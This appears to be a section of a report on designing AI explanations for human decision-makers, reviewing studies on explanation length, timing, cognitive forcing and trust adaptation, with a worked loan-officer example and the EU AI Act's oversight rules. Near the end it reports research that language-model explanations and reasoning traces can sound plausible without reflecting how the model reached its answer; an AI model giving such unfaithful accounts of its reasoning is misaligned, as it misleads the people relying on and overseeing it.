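One possible solution is to show only part of an explanation, which is shorter and leaves the user something to work out. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested this in two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network in which each link had a length. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Participants received suggested solutions, some of them wrong, with no explanation, a partial one or a full one.

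Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. If people had been too overloaded to use the full explanations, or had simply trusted them, the partial ones should have reduced overreliance more.

As with the mazes, a patient user can verify the answers in both tasks. A full explanation of a path or a correction leaves the user little work to check the answer, and cutting part of it adds to that work. The result is a good reason to keep material that users need for verification. It applies less to loans, where half of the usual explanation may not help users verify anything.

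De Jong (2026) looks back on these experiments in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* and reports that participants engaged with the partial explanations when they felt able to reason for themselves and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. If so, partial explanations fail in exactly the cases where users most need help.

### Adding detail for breast cancer clinicians

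*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) is one of the few tests of amount with professionals. Its 28 American participants, about 60% of them radiologists, classified ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. They judged ten images alone and then ten at each of four levels of support:

1. the AI's classification;
2. the classification with a probability for each of the three options;
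3. the same, with the suspected tumour marked on the image;
4. the same, with areas of high and low confidence marked separately.

After each set, they rated mental demand and stress on five-point scales. The discussion section says the most detailed level raised mental demand, but the results don't support this. Mental demand was slightly lower at all three levels with added detail than with the bare classification, by 0.04 to 0.18 points, and none of the differences was significant. Stress was 0.39 points higher at the third level (p = 0.015), but this is one low p-value among six comparisons, and a standard correction for six tests would require p below 0.008. Stress was also lower at the fourth level than at the third, although the fourth had more detail.

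Everyone saw the levels of explanation in the same order, so practice may have made the later ones feel easier, or tiredness may have made them feel worse. The researchers also analysed diagnostic accuracy by the AI's confidence, not by level of explanation. The experiment gives no sign that this much detail overloaded clinicians, but these limitations mean it can't show whether the detail helped them.

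When clinicians saw that the AI's confidence was below 90%, they agreed with it less (p = 0.005) and took longer (p = 0.009) than when they saw no probability. This single number made them more careful, but it is unclear whether they were more careful about the right images.

### One case or the whole model

A summary of the whole model, like the weights in Jakubik and colleagues' lending pilot, is the same for every applicant, so users need to read it only once. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalyzed two experiments on loans and hiring to compare such summaries with explanations of single cases among 242 people.

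When the AI was right, people with explanations of the single case decided correctly more often (odds ratio 1.46, p = 0.03). The coefficients in the paper imply the following rates:

| AI's confidence | Whole-model explanation | One-case explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 49% | 59% |
| High | 73% | 81% |

This analysis includes only cases where the AI's prediction was right, so being correct means agreeing with the AI. Single-case explanations reduced underreliance. The test of whether they also helped people reject bad advice used only 133 decisions, in which the AI was wrong and had low confidence. The effect there seemed to depend on need for cognition, or enjoyment of effortful thinking. Single-case explanations reduced overreliance among low scorers and increased it among high scorers (p = 0.041 for the difference).

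That result needs a second experiment before anyone bases a design on it. The overreliance rates in the paper's text are hard to reconcile with those implied by its coefficients for the hiring task, although both sets change in the same directions. In the text, overreliance falls from 28% to 11% among low scorers and rises from 17% to 24% among high scorers. The coefficients imply a fall from 81% to 62% for low scorers and a rise from 67% to 80% for high scorers.

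The comparison between explaining one case and explaining the whole model is also confounded. In the loan task, the "whole-model" explanations were if-then rules from Anchors, a method designed to explain single predictions. Part of the difference in results may therefore come from using rules instead of weights.

The right explanation for the loan officer depends on what she has to check. A summary saying that income usually matters most can't show her that this applicant's income is wrong. She might still want that summary once, during training, to learn which facts the AI never sees.

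### Signs, highlights and sentences

Small changes in an explanation's form can matter as much as its length. *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared feature weights with a plus or minus sign, which shows the direction of each input's effect, with weights that show only how much each input mattered. In the main experiment, 335 participants tried to predict an AI's output from five attributes of a wine, a forest or a person.

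The researchers inferred how each participant reasoned by finding which of several simulated strategies best matched their answers. People given signed weights added up the bars on each side. Only 37% to 39% of sessions with unsigned weights fitted this strategy, and 22% to 35% fitted one that ignored the explanation. A student in an earlier interview study had stopped using the unsigned weights because "it didn't really make sense". Adding a plus or minus sign barely lengthens an explanation, but leaving it out seems to have made people give up on the rest of it.

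Rawshan and colleagues then varied the number of attributes from one to nine for their simulated users. Without an explanation, these users predicted the AI's answers less well as attributes were added, while with signed weights they did better. Because the users were simulated, this is only a hypothesis about human readers. The task is also easy with signed weights, since adding them up gives the AI's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

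Sentences and highlights have different effects again. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 95 people whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. An AI that was right 80% of the time gave its verdict alone, with a written reason, with highlighted words or with both. These are the averages for the 47 trained tutors and the 48 people recruited online:

| What they saw | Seconds per item, tutors | Seconds per item, others | Overreliance, tutors | Overreliance, others |
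|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 5.9 | 6.9 | 66% | 76% |
| Written reason | 10.3 | 11.9 | 75% | 80% |
| Highlights | 11.1 | 12.6 | 65% | 79% |
| Both | 11.9 | 12.1 | 72% | 84% |

Explanations nearly doubled the time people took and did not significantly improve their accuracy. Written reasons increased overreliance (p = 0.004) and reduced underreliance, so they mainly made people agree with the AI more often. Highlights had no significant effect on overreliance (p = 0.48). The overreliance rates overstate the AI's influence, because people who saw no AI verdict gave the same wrong answers as the AI 52% to 54% of the time.

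People took hardly longer with both forms of the tutoring message than with one. In the strategy game that Anderson and colleagues studied, however, showing two explanations together added more time than the sum of what each added alone. The tutoring messages may have been short enough for people to take in both at once, or people may have read one and ignored the other.

A designer who wants users to check something has little reason, on this evidence, to turn a list of weights into a paragraph.

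### Who benefits from more detail

Studies conflict on whether explanations help people who enjoy effortful thinking. In de Jong and colleagues' experiments, these people benefited more from explanations, but in Cau and Spano's reanalysis, one-case explanations made them rely more on wrong advice. The first result should count for more because it comes from 474 people doing tasks with checkable answers, while the second comes from 133 decisions. But the first result may hold only for tasks where thinking harder can lead people to the right answer. Someone who studies the weights behind an uncertain loan score, for example, may just find more reasons to believe it.

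Expertise is equally hard to design for. The tutors in Chen and colleagues' experiment overrelied less than the other participants (66% against 74% across all conditions) but were less accurate overall (71% against 75%), because they also rejected more of the AI's correct verdicts. They did no better than the others when working without AI. They were trained, but their average age was 22, and they may have overestimated their skill.

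De Jong suggests that novices could benefit from a design that makes them reason first, while experts who can already evaluate the AI's advice would find it tedious. This is plausible, but he poses it as a research question. Among the breast cancer clinicians, older participants reported less mental demand, but the statistics for this look far too strong for 28 people, probably because the analysis treated one person's repeated ratings as if they came from several people.

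The bank would do better to group its officers by how they respond to scores than by job title or personality. If its records show that some officers rarely catch wrong scores and others rarely accept right ones, it can try a different panel with each group. Until then, one short panel for everyone is easier to test.

### A reading-time budget

Suppose the bank moves the loan officer to a queue of small loans, where she has to handle 40 applications an hour. The time available for an explanation follows from a few lines of arithmetic:

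1. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so each case gets 90.
2. Reading the application takes 50, which leaves 40.
3. At 240 words a minute she reads four words a second. A 250-word explanation takes about 62 seconds and doesn't fit.
4. An 80-word explanation takes 20 seconds and leaves 20 for checking something and recording the decision.

If the bank insisted on the longer text, each case would take about 112 seconds, so she could handle 32 an hour, with no time to check anything she had read. To handle more, she would have to spend less time on the application or stop reading the text partway.

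This explanation has 80 words:

> The score is 71, the cut-off is 60, and an average applicant scores 50. The income of £30,000 added 14 points (bank statement, page 2). The card payment missed on 4 April added 11 (card record). The loan size added 4, and six years with one employer took off 8. If the income or the missed payment was recorded wrongly, the score could fall to the cut-off or below. The AI did not use the notes on this applicant's file.

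The explanation includes both facts that could change the recommendation, including the one in the applicant's favour, and shows where to check them. It also warns the officer about information that the AI lacks. A table would probably be even faster to read, since most of the text is numbers. Unfamiliar terms would slow the officer down. If the times in Lage and colleagues' experiments carry over, one new concept takes about six seconds, nearly a third of the 20 seconds available.

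The other 170 words might have described how often the AI had been right about similar applicants, how income and loan size affect each other's weights, and what the applicant could change. They might also have included a warning that scores are less reliable for self-employed people. Most officers would never miss that warning, but an officer with a self-employed applicant could not know it was gone. A fixed 80-word text therefore loses rare but important facts first, unless the software adds them when they apply.

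The cut must not make the text false. Removing the last sentence would make the text less complete, but dropping the 4 points for loan size while still presenting the list as the whole score would make it unsound. The bank can also keep the longer version behind a link, so officers who don't need it spend no time on it.

The budget limits how long an explanation can be, but it doesn't show whether the explanation is worth reading. In the tutoring experiment, people had time to read the written reasons but made no better decisions. The 50 seconds are also an average. An application with three employers and a guarantor may take all 90 seconds, and the officer is then likely to skip the panel when she could most use it.

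### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to come with instructions containing "concise, complete, correct and clear" information that the organisation using the system can understand. In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, "correct" requires soundness and "complete" requires completeness, while "concise" limits how complete the information can be.

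These instructions are for the bank, and Article 13 doesn't require all of them to appear beside every score, so the conflict is milder than it looks. The bank could keep full documentation of the model's accuracy and limits, teach officers the parts that apply to every case, and use the panel for what is specific to one applicant. But Article 13 also requires the system to be transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and keeping instructions on file won't achieve that alone.

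Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to remain aware of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or override it. The article sets no reading time, word limit or acceptable rate of overreliance. An officer who had to review 40 applications an hour, each with a 250-word explanation, would be allowed to override any score but would seldom have time to find a reason to do so.

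These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending EU law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the other uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

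## Choosing when to show an explanation

A loan officer who handles 40 loans an hour doesn't have time to read the 250-word explanation for every loan, but she could read it only when it was likely to help. When the explanation appears also affects how she uses it.

| When the explanation appears | What the officer does | Effort added | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Reads the application, score and explanation, then decides | Full reading time on every case | Overreliance, if she skims it and takes its presence as a sign of quality |
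| On request | Reads the application and score, and opens the explanation if she wants it | A click and reading time on cases she picks | Overreliance when a wrong score looks right |
| After her own answer | Records a decision, sees the score and explanation, then keeps or changes her answer | An extra decision on every case | Underreliance, if she defends her first answer |
| In stages | Reads the score and one line, then opens further layers if she wants them | A few seconds on every case, more if she goes deeper | Overreliance, if the important fact is in a layer she never opens |
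| On selected cases | Reads an explanation only when software flags the case | Full reading time on flagged cases | Overreliance on unflagged cases |

No experiment appears to compare all five, so a designer has to combine evidence from studies that compare two or three at a time.

### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three kinds of cognitive forcing. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and rated four possible replacements. Whenever the AI was wrong, its list left out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, so participants could catch the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph.

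The forcing designs worked like this:

- on demand, where participants clicked a button to see the AI's suggestion and explanation;
- answer first, where they chose for themselves, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change their answer;
- wait, where a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image before both appeared.

Other participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a statement of the AI's confidence, or had no AI. Each of the 199 participants used two of the designs. These are the results for meals where the AI picked the wrong ingredient:

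| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance (p = 0.003), but it recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost by seeing the AI's wrong suggestions. For the complete decision, including the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show which is best. Its on-demand design hid the AI's suggestion as well as the reasons, so people may behave differently when a screen shows the score and hides only the reasons.

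Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale) and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 versus 3.78), though the
second difference was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues still describe a trade-off between liking and performance, mainly because people who liked and trusted a design more did worse when the AI was wrong. That correlation may only show that people who trust an AI tend both to like it and to follow it.

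They also report that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of complete decisions that were right from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on this trait, and from 3% to 6% among those who scored low. Only the first gain was significant, but the difference between the two gains is about 1.4 times its standard error, judging by the published tests, so it could easily be due to chance. The gains were similar for picking the ingredient alone, at 21 and 17 points. High scorers were also the only group that liked the forcing designs significantly less. Cau and Spano later found no significant difference in accuracy between high and low scorers, which is another reason not to build an interface around this trait.

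### Whether forcing causes underreliance or load

Forcing made people better at handling wrong suggestions, yet it left their overall accuracy at picking the ingredient almost unchanged, at 57% against 56%. They must therefore have done worse when the AI was right. The paper doesn't report that figure, but it follows from the averages:

1. Each set of 12 scored meals included 3 on which the AI was wrong.
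2. With immediate explanations, people were right on 56% of the 12 meals and 8% of those 3. That leaves about 72% on the other 9.
3. With forcing, the same calculation gives about 67%.

Underreliance therefore rose from roughly 28% to 33%. This is an estimate, and nobody tested whether the rise could be due to chance, but it fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' description of the same experiment.

Even a five-point rise matters because most of the AI's predictions are right. If forcing people to think about every case raises their accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the AI is right, it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. With a more accurate AI, it would do more harm than good, unless accepting a wrong prediction is much worse than rejecting a right one.

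Forcing did not noticeably increase load in this experiment. Difficulty ratings were 2.84 with forcing and 2.86 without it. But a single question after a block of meals measures load only roughly, and someone who clicks a button or waits 30 seconds has not necessarily worked harder.

The wait might not even slow the loan officer down. She needs 50 seconds to read an application, so the bank could hide the score for the first 30. She could then start reading before she knew the AI's answer, although the delay wouldn't force her to.

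### Six kinds of support for choosing meals

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, later compared more ways of prompting thought. They split 108 people into six groups of 18, each with a different kind of support, and asked them to choose meals suitable for someone managing diabetes. For each of 20 questions, participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw it again with their group's support.

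| Support | What participants saw or did |
|---|---|
| Text explanation | Read the AI's reasons |
| Visual explanation | Saw the relevant parts of the picture highlighted and labelled |
| Confidence | Saw the AI's confidence beside an estimate of their own |
| Self-rating | Rated their own confidence and guessed the AI's |
| Questions | Read questions from the AI that prompted them to reconsider |
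| Performance chart | Compared their own past accuracy with the AI's |

Showing confidence improved accuracy (p = 0.004). Self-ratings (p = 0.674) and questions (p = 0.302) did not, although both were meant to make people think harder. Two of the paper's findings are not a sound basis for a design because it reports them inconsistently. It attributes the improvement in accuracy to text explanations in some places and to visual explanations in others. It also says both that the AI's questions improved people's judgement of when to follow the AI and that they made that judgement worse.

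The six groups did not differ significantly on a combined rating of consistency and cognitive load (p = 0.263), but participants rated the questions lower than text explanations for ease and usefulness (3.9 against 5.4). With 18 people per group, the experiment could have missed a considerable difference in load.

Overreliance and underreliance rates can be calculated from the paper's counts of answers before and after the AI's suggestion, pooled across all six groups. When the AI was wrong, participants ended up wrong in 358 of 486 cases, or 74%. But they had already been wrong in 58% of those cases on their own, so much of this apparent overreliance was coincidental. When the AI was right, they ended up wrong in 343 of 1,674 cases, an underreliance rate of 20%. Because the counts are pooled, it's impossible to tell from them which support changed either rate. The experiment also can't be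 used to test whether answering alone first helps, because every participant did so.

In Schemmer and colleagues' study, participants also answered first, and they mostly kept their answers whether the AI was right or wrong. Answering first therefore seems to work best when users have good judgement and can recognise the AI's mistakes. It is a poor choice for novices with an accurate AI, since it gives them a weak first answer to defend.

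### Revealing detail in stages

Staged explanations, also called progressive disclosure, start short and reveal more when the user asks. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, arrived at this idea by studying a program that judged how positive a piece of writing was. In their first study, 74 people used two versions while writing about an emotional experience. One showed only an overall rating, and the other also coloured each word by its effect on the rating.

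Before trying the two versions, participants expected the one with coloured words to be more accurate. Afterwards, half preferred each version. Thirteen people complained that the colours were distracting, but NASA-TLX workload scores were almost identical for the two versions (p = 0.95). With less to look at, 24% of those who preferred the plain version said it took the whole context into account, although both versions used the same word-by-word model.

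In a second study, with 12 students, some wanted to see only the few most important words, while one who had already seen the coloured words still wanted an explanation of why the program worked as it did. Springer and Whittaker proposed, but did not test, a design to suit both. The program would show its rating, then a sentence about the method, then the most important words, then the rest, with each layer appearing on request. They also suggested that simple early feedback could help users by hiding some of the system's errors. Hiding errors might make a mood tracker more pleasant to use, but a loan officer needs to see the errors a system makes.

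*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) reports a direct test of staging, in which 32 people received a summary or a detailed explanation of the data behind a property-recommendation tool, either all at once or in stages. People who received the detailed version in stages wrote the best critiques of the tool and reported about as much load as people with summaries. Detail shown all at once did not consistently produce better critiques than a summary. The result for staging is encouraging, but each group had only about eight people, and they evaluated the tool as a whole instead of deciding whether to accept its predictions.

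The order of the layers matters because many people will see only the first. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) found through interviews and observations that tired users skipped long texts and read only the opening sentence. So the loan officer's first layer should contain whatever could change her decision, such as "The missed payment on 4 April added 11 points", and leave the method for later. *Precision Proactivity* (2025) adds that optional detail should help with the current task, not introduce a new one. For example, a link beside the missed payment should open the card record, not an essay on how the bank scores payment history.

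### When users don't know they need help

An on-demand explanation saves time when users can tell which predictions to question. But they will open it only if they suspect a problem and believe the explanation would help. Users have no reason to suspect a wrong prediction that looks reasonable, so they don't open the explanation in many of the cases where it could prevent overreliance.

Springer and Whittaker found that people worked with simple theories of the program and examined it closely only when it did something they didn't expect. In a later extension, they found people were more likely to consult explanations while working out how a system operated. If the same is true of loan officers, they will open the panel often in their first week and seldom after that, even when the AI starts making a new kind of mistake.

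Some people also avoid explanations for other reasons, as in Chan's loan experiment, where more than half declined to see one. The number of clicks is therefore a poor measure of whether an on-demand design works. A low number could mean that officers rarely need help or that they don't recognise when they do. The bank could find out which by automatically showing explanations in a random sample of cases where officers didn't open one, and checking whether decisions improve.

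A more informative button would also help. If 71 seems plausible, the officer has no reason to click "Why this score?", but a button labelled "One late payment decided this score" would give her a claim she might be able to dispute.

### Matching the explanation to the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, by Srinivasan and Thomason, users don't choose when to see an explanation. Participants worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, made a final decision, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. People with degrees answered school science questions in one task, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms in the other.

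Doctors' trust in the AI predicted both overreliance and underreliance. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. These rates cover only cases where the doctor and the AI initially disagreed.

The researchers therefore changed what the AI showed based on the last trust rating. If the rating was below 5, the AI added three or four sentences supporting its answer. If the rating was above 8, the AI gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. Otherwise, it showed no explanation.

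Showing supporting explanations when trust was low reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and the AI. Showing reasons against the AI's answer when trust was high reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%. In both cases, the two error rates combined also fell, so people had not simply exchanged one error for the other. Always showing either kind of explanation worked less well. Doctors who always saw supporting explanations were less accurate than doctors who saw none.

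Most of these tests used a simulated AI, but one used a language model, Meta's LLaMA 3.1, to help people with the science questions. Each group had 30 people.

| Trust before the decision | Measure | No adaptation | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Underreliance | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Above 8 | Overreliance | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Below 5 or above 8 | Correct final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |

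Part of the benefit may have come from slowing people down, since participants who received a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. In a separate test, a 10-second pause after the AI's answer, with no explanation, reduced errors when trust was high. When trust was low, a 10-second message saying that the AI was thinking did not help, which suggests that people who doubted the AI needed reasons and not just time. The comparisons are also imperfect because an explanation can change a person's later trust, and so change which of their decisions count as low-trust. The two groups may therefore differ in more than what they were shown.

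### Estimating trust outside a laboratory

The adaptation depended on people reporting their trust after every case. A loan officer who did that 40 times an hour would lose time, and she might give the answer she thought her manager wanted. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried to estimate trust from the record of each session. One method used the AI's accuracy over the last five problems. Others used a running average that gave more weight to recent results.

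None of the methods estimated trust well. The best method's estimates had a correlation of 0.51 with the trust that new participants reported, and no method had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting moments of high or low trust. An interface that relied on these estimates would often show reasons against a prediction the user already doubted, or reasons for one the user was about to accept anyway.

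A bank would do worse still, because most of these methods need to know whether the AI was right. Participants found out within seconds, but the bank finds out months later, if at all. It could instead look at how often the employee overrides the AI's score, but frequent overrides might mean either that she distrusts a good AI or that she has been correcting a bad one.

High trust isn't always a mistake. If the AI is right 97% of the time and the officer much less often, a trust rating of 9 is reasonable, and showing arguments against every prediction would mostly create underreliance. A system that gives doubters only reasons to agree is also a little troubling. *Adjust for Trust* recommends telling users that the AI is modelling their trust.

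### Explaining 8 cases out of 40

Software can choose when to show an explanation using facts about the case instead of guesses about the user. The loan officer has 40 seconds to spare on each of 40 cases an hour, or 1,600 seconds in total. Reading the 62-second explanation every time would take 2,480 seconds. If the software flags 8 cases and shows the explanation only for those, reading takes 496 seconds and leaves 1,104 for checking documents and recording decisions.

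Suppose that the AI is wrong on 6 of the 40 cases and the flag catches 4 of them:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 8 | 32 |
| Wrong predictions | 4 | 2 |
| Share wrong | 50% | 6% |

The officer now knows which cases to look at, but two wrong predictions have no explanation. She may also take the missing flag as a sign that someone has checked the case. How much this matters depends on how accurate the flag is.

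Suppose she would notice 2 of the 6 mistakes from the applications alone, and that an explanation lets her catch three-quarters of the flagged ones. If the flag finds 4 of the 6, she catches 3, so she is better off even if she stops looking for mistakes in the other 32 cases. If the flag finds only 2 and she stops checking unflagged cases, she catches 1.5 on average, fewer than with no flag. When she checks only flagged cases, the flag has to find at least 3 of the 6 mistakes to be worth having.

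The bank could still show a short explanation for those cases. The 80-word version takes 20 seconds, so showing it on 32 cases and the long version on 8 would take 1,136 seconds. That leaves 464 seconds an hour for checking, or 58 for each flagged case if she checks only those.

Cognitive forcing also makes more sense on flagged cases, as Buçinca and colleagues suggest. If the rates from the meal experiment applied here, forcing on all 40 cases would lead the officer to correct about 1.1 more wrong predictions an hour but reject 1.7 more right ones. Forcing on only the 8 flagged cases would lead the officer to correct 0.8 more wrong predictions and reject 0.2 more right ones. The rates for loans may differ, so the bank would need to measure its own, but forcing is more likely to help where wrong predictions are concentrated.

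### Choosing the flag

Each obvious trigger has a weakness.

| Trigger | What it is likely to catch | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's confidence is low | Cases the AI finds ambiguous | Confident mistakes |
| The score is close to the cut-off | Cases that a small error could tip | Large errors |
| The application is unusual | Impossible or rare combinations of facts | Ordinary-looking applications with a wrong fact |
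| The officer's first answer differs from the AI's | Mistakes she can recognise | Mistakes she shares with the AI |

*Less or More* (Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2025) tested the confidence trigger on a simulated smartwatch that recommended everyday actions. A language model stated its confidence in each recommendation, and the researchers adjusted that figure by having the model answer five more times and comparing the answers. Explanations appeared automatically when confidence was low and otherwise only on request. The 44 participants liked having control, but opening explanations took extra effort. Short explanations that were always visible did more for trust and satisfaction, and led people to accept more recommendations than no explanation did. Greater trust and acceptance don't show that people made better choices, but the result suggests that users may not welcome a display that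 keeps changing.

If the bank flagged only scores within five points of the cut-off of 60, it would miss the officer's 71, even though one wrongly recorded payment could account for the extra 11 points. It could instead flag any score that could fall to the cut-off if one fact turned out to be wrong. An unusual-case detector, like the warning in the apartment experiment, would catch different mistakes, so the bank might use both and limit the total number of flags to what officers have time to read.

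Disagreement between the officer and the AI can be a good trigger for showing an explanation. Suppose that the officer is right on 70% of cases by herself and that her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. She would then disagree with it on about 14 of the 40 cases, including about 4 of the 6 on which it is wrong. The first flag caught as many mistakes, but this trigger takes about 890 seconds of reading instead of 496, plus the time to record a first answer. In practice, it may catch fewer mistakes, because the same misleading application may lead both her and the AI to the wrong answer.

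The bank can compare triggers on old loans by counting how many wrong predictions each would have caught per explanation shown. This works only for loans the bank made, and a trigger that does well on those loans could be poor at finding people the AI wrongly recommended declining.

It should also show the explanation on a couple of random unflagged cases an hour. That takes 124 seconds, and the officer would have some reason to stay alert if she didn't know which cases were random. At the error rate in the example, about a dozen of the predictions in these cases would be wrong over 100 hours of work. If the bank later found many more, it would know that the flag was missing mistakes.

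## Long written explanations from language models

If the bank has a language model write its explanations, a 2,000-word text costs hardly more than an 80-word one. Models also tend to write at length by default. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) attribute this to people's preference for long, detailed answers, since developers train models partly on people's ratings.

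Longer explanations can mislead readers. Marusich and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which people overestimated a language model's accuracy when they saw its default explanations. Participants were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, although the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

Fluent text can also make a wrong answer sound right. A model asked to justify the loan officer's score of 71 might write that the missed payment in April suggests the applicant is struggling, which sounds sensible even if the bank's own payment system failed that week. If the bank asked it to justify a score of 45 instead, the same model could write just as fluently that one missed payment in six years of steady work is not unusual.

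The text also doesn't necessarily describe how the AI reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes plausibility, whether an explanation makes sense to people, from faithfulness, whether it reflects what the model did. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that models' accounts of their own answers lack the explanatory power they appear to have, and calls presenting them as explanations a "dark pattern", or deceptive design. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose that experts test AI outputs against real outcomes instead of trying to explain them afterwards. Faithfulness matters to the loan officer mainly when the score is wrong. A faithful explanation would show her that the score depended on the missed payment, but a merely plausible one might not mention it.

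### Reasons, sources and reasoning traces

A chatbot can put several kinds of text beside its answer, and they let the officer check different things.

| What the screen shows | Example | What the officer can check |
|---|---|---|
| A reason | "The income is low for a loan of this size." | Whether the argument makes sense, but not whether it affected the score |
| A source | A link to page 2 of the bank statement | Whether the document supports the claim |
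| A reasoning trace | The text the model generated before its answer, often long and with false starts | Whether the steps follow from each other, if she has time |
| A summary of the trace | "Compared income with loan size, then looked at payment history." | Very little, because the details are missing |

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) cite evidence that reasoning traces don't reliably reflect the model's computation, even though they look like a record of it. A trace can also contain mistakes and still end in a right answer. According to the paper, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries of traces rather than the traces themselves.

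### Whether people open the sources

*Show me the evidence*, by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), also reports the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, with more detail about what participants opened. Each of the 208 participants considered eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and was wrong about half of them. Participants chose between using its verdict and doing more research. They could open the two documents behind the verdict by clicking boxes on the same screen.

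One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's level of certainty, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty score.

| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Decisions in which they reported using the documents | 68% | 71% | 65% |
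| Decisions in which they reported using the explanation | 34% | 61% | 59% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Right verdicts used | 73% | 76% | 71% |

People given a written explanation were much less likely to open every document, but they reported using the documents about as often as people without one. The explanations quoted the documents, so some people may have found what they needed in the quotations or in a single document. Explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts (p = 0.164), but each group saw only about 276 wrong verdicts, too few to rule out a ten-point rise in overreliance.

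The setting also encouraged people to look at the documents. Participants had up to five minutes per claim, and Warren and colleagues dropped 22 people who failed attention checks. In an early trial, people read the documents so closely that they ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to make people take the AI into account. The loan officer, with only 40 seconds to spare, would probably open far fewer documents.

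Kim and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Theta's answers were right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without links to outside web pages as sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones.

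Warren and colleagues report that participants in that experiment clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time, and suggest that the benefit came more from the sources' credibility than from the pages' content. That could explain why people accepted more right answers, but a respectable-looking link should also make a wrong answer more believable. A likelier explanation is that a minority clicked and found that the page contradicted the answer. The researchers had checked that the linked pages were accurate, but real chatbots sometimes invent sources or link to pages that don't support their claims, so links may help less in practice.

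### Recommendations with and without a written rationale

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment at MIT Solve, which holds competitions for projects with a social purpose. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 community screeners took part. They made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 health proposals should advance. Some worked alone, some saw only recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4, and some also saw written rationales for the recommendations.

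Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to match the AI's recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. Both groups with AI help made better decisions than the group without it. Adding rationales made evaluators follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions further.

A 2026 analysis of the experiment is less favourable to rationales. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) summarises it as finding that bare recommendations improved decisions compared with having no AI, while recommendations with rationales did not. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that evaluators who saw rationales rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The two analyses differ on whether AI advice with a rationale is better than none, but in both, people given rationales followed the AI more than people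 given bare recommendations and made no better decisions. Decisions were judged by how closely they matched the panel's, since nobody knows yet which proposals will succeed.

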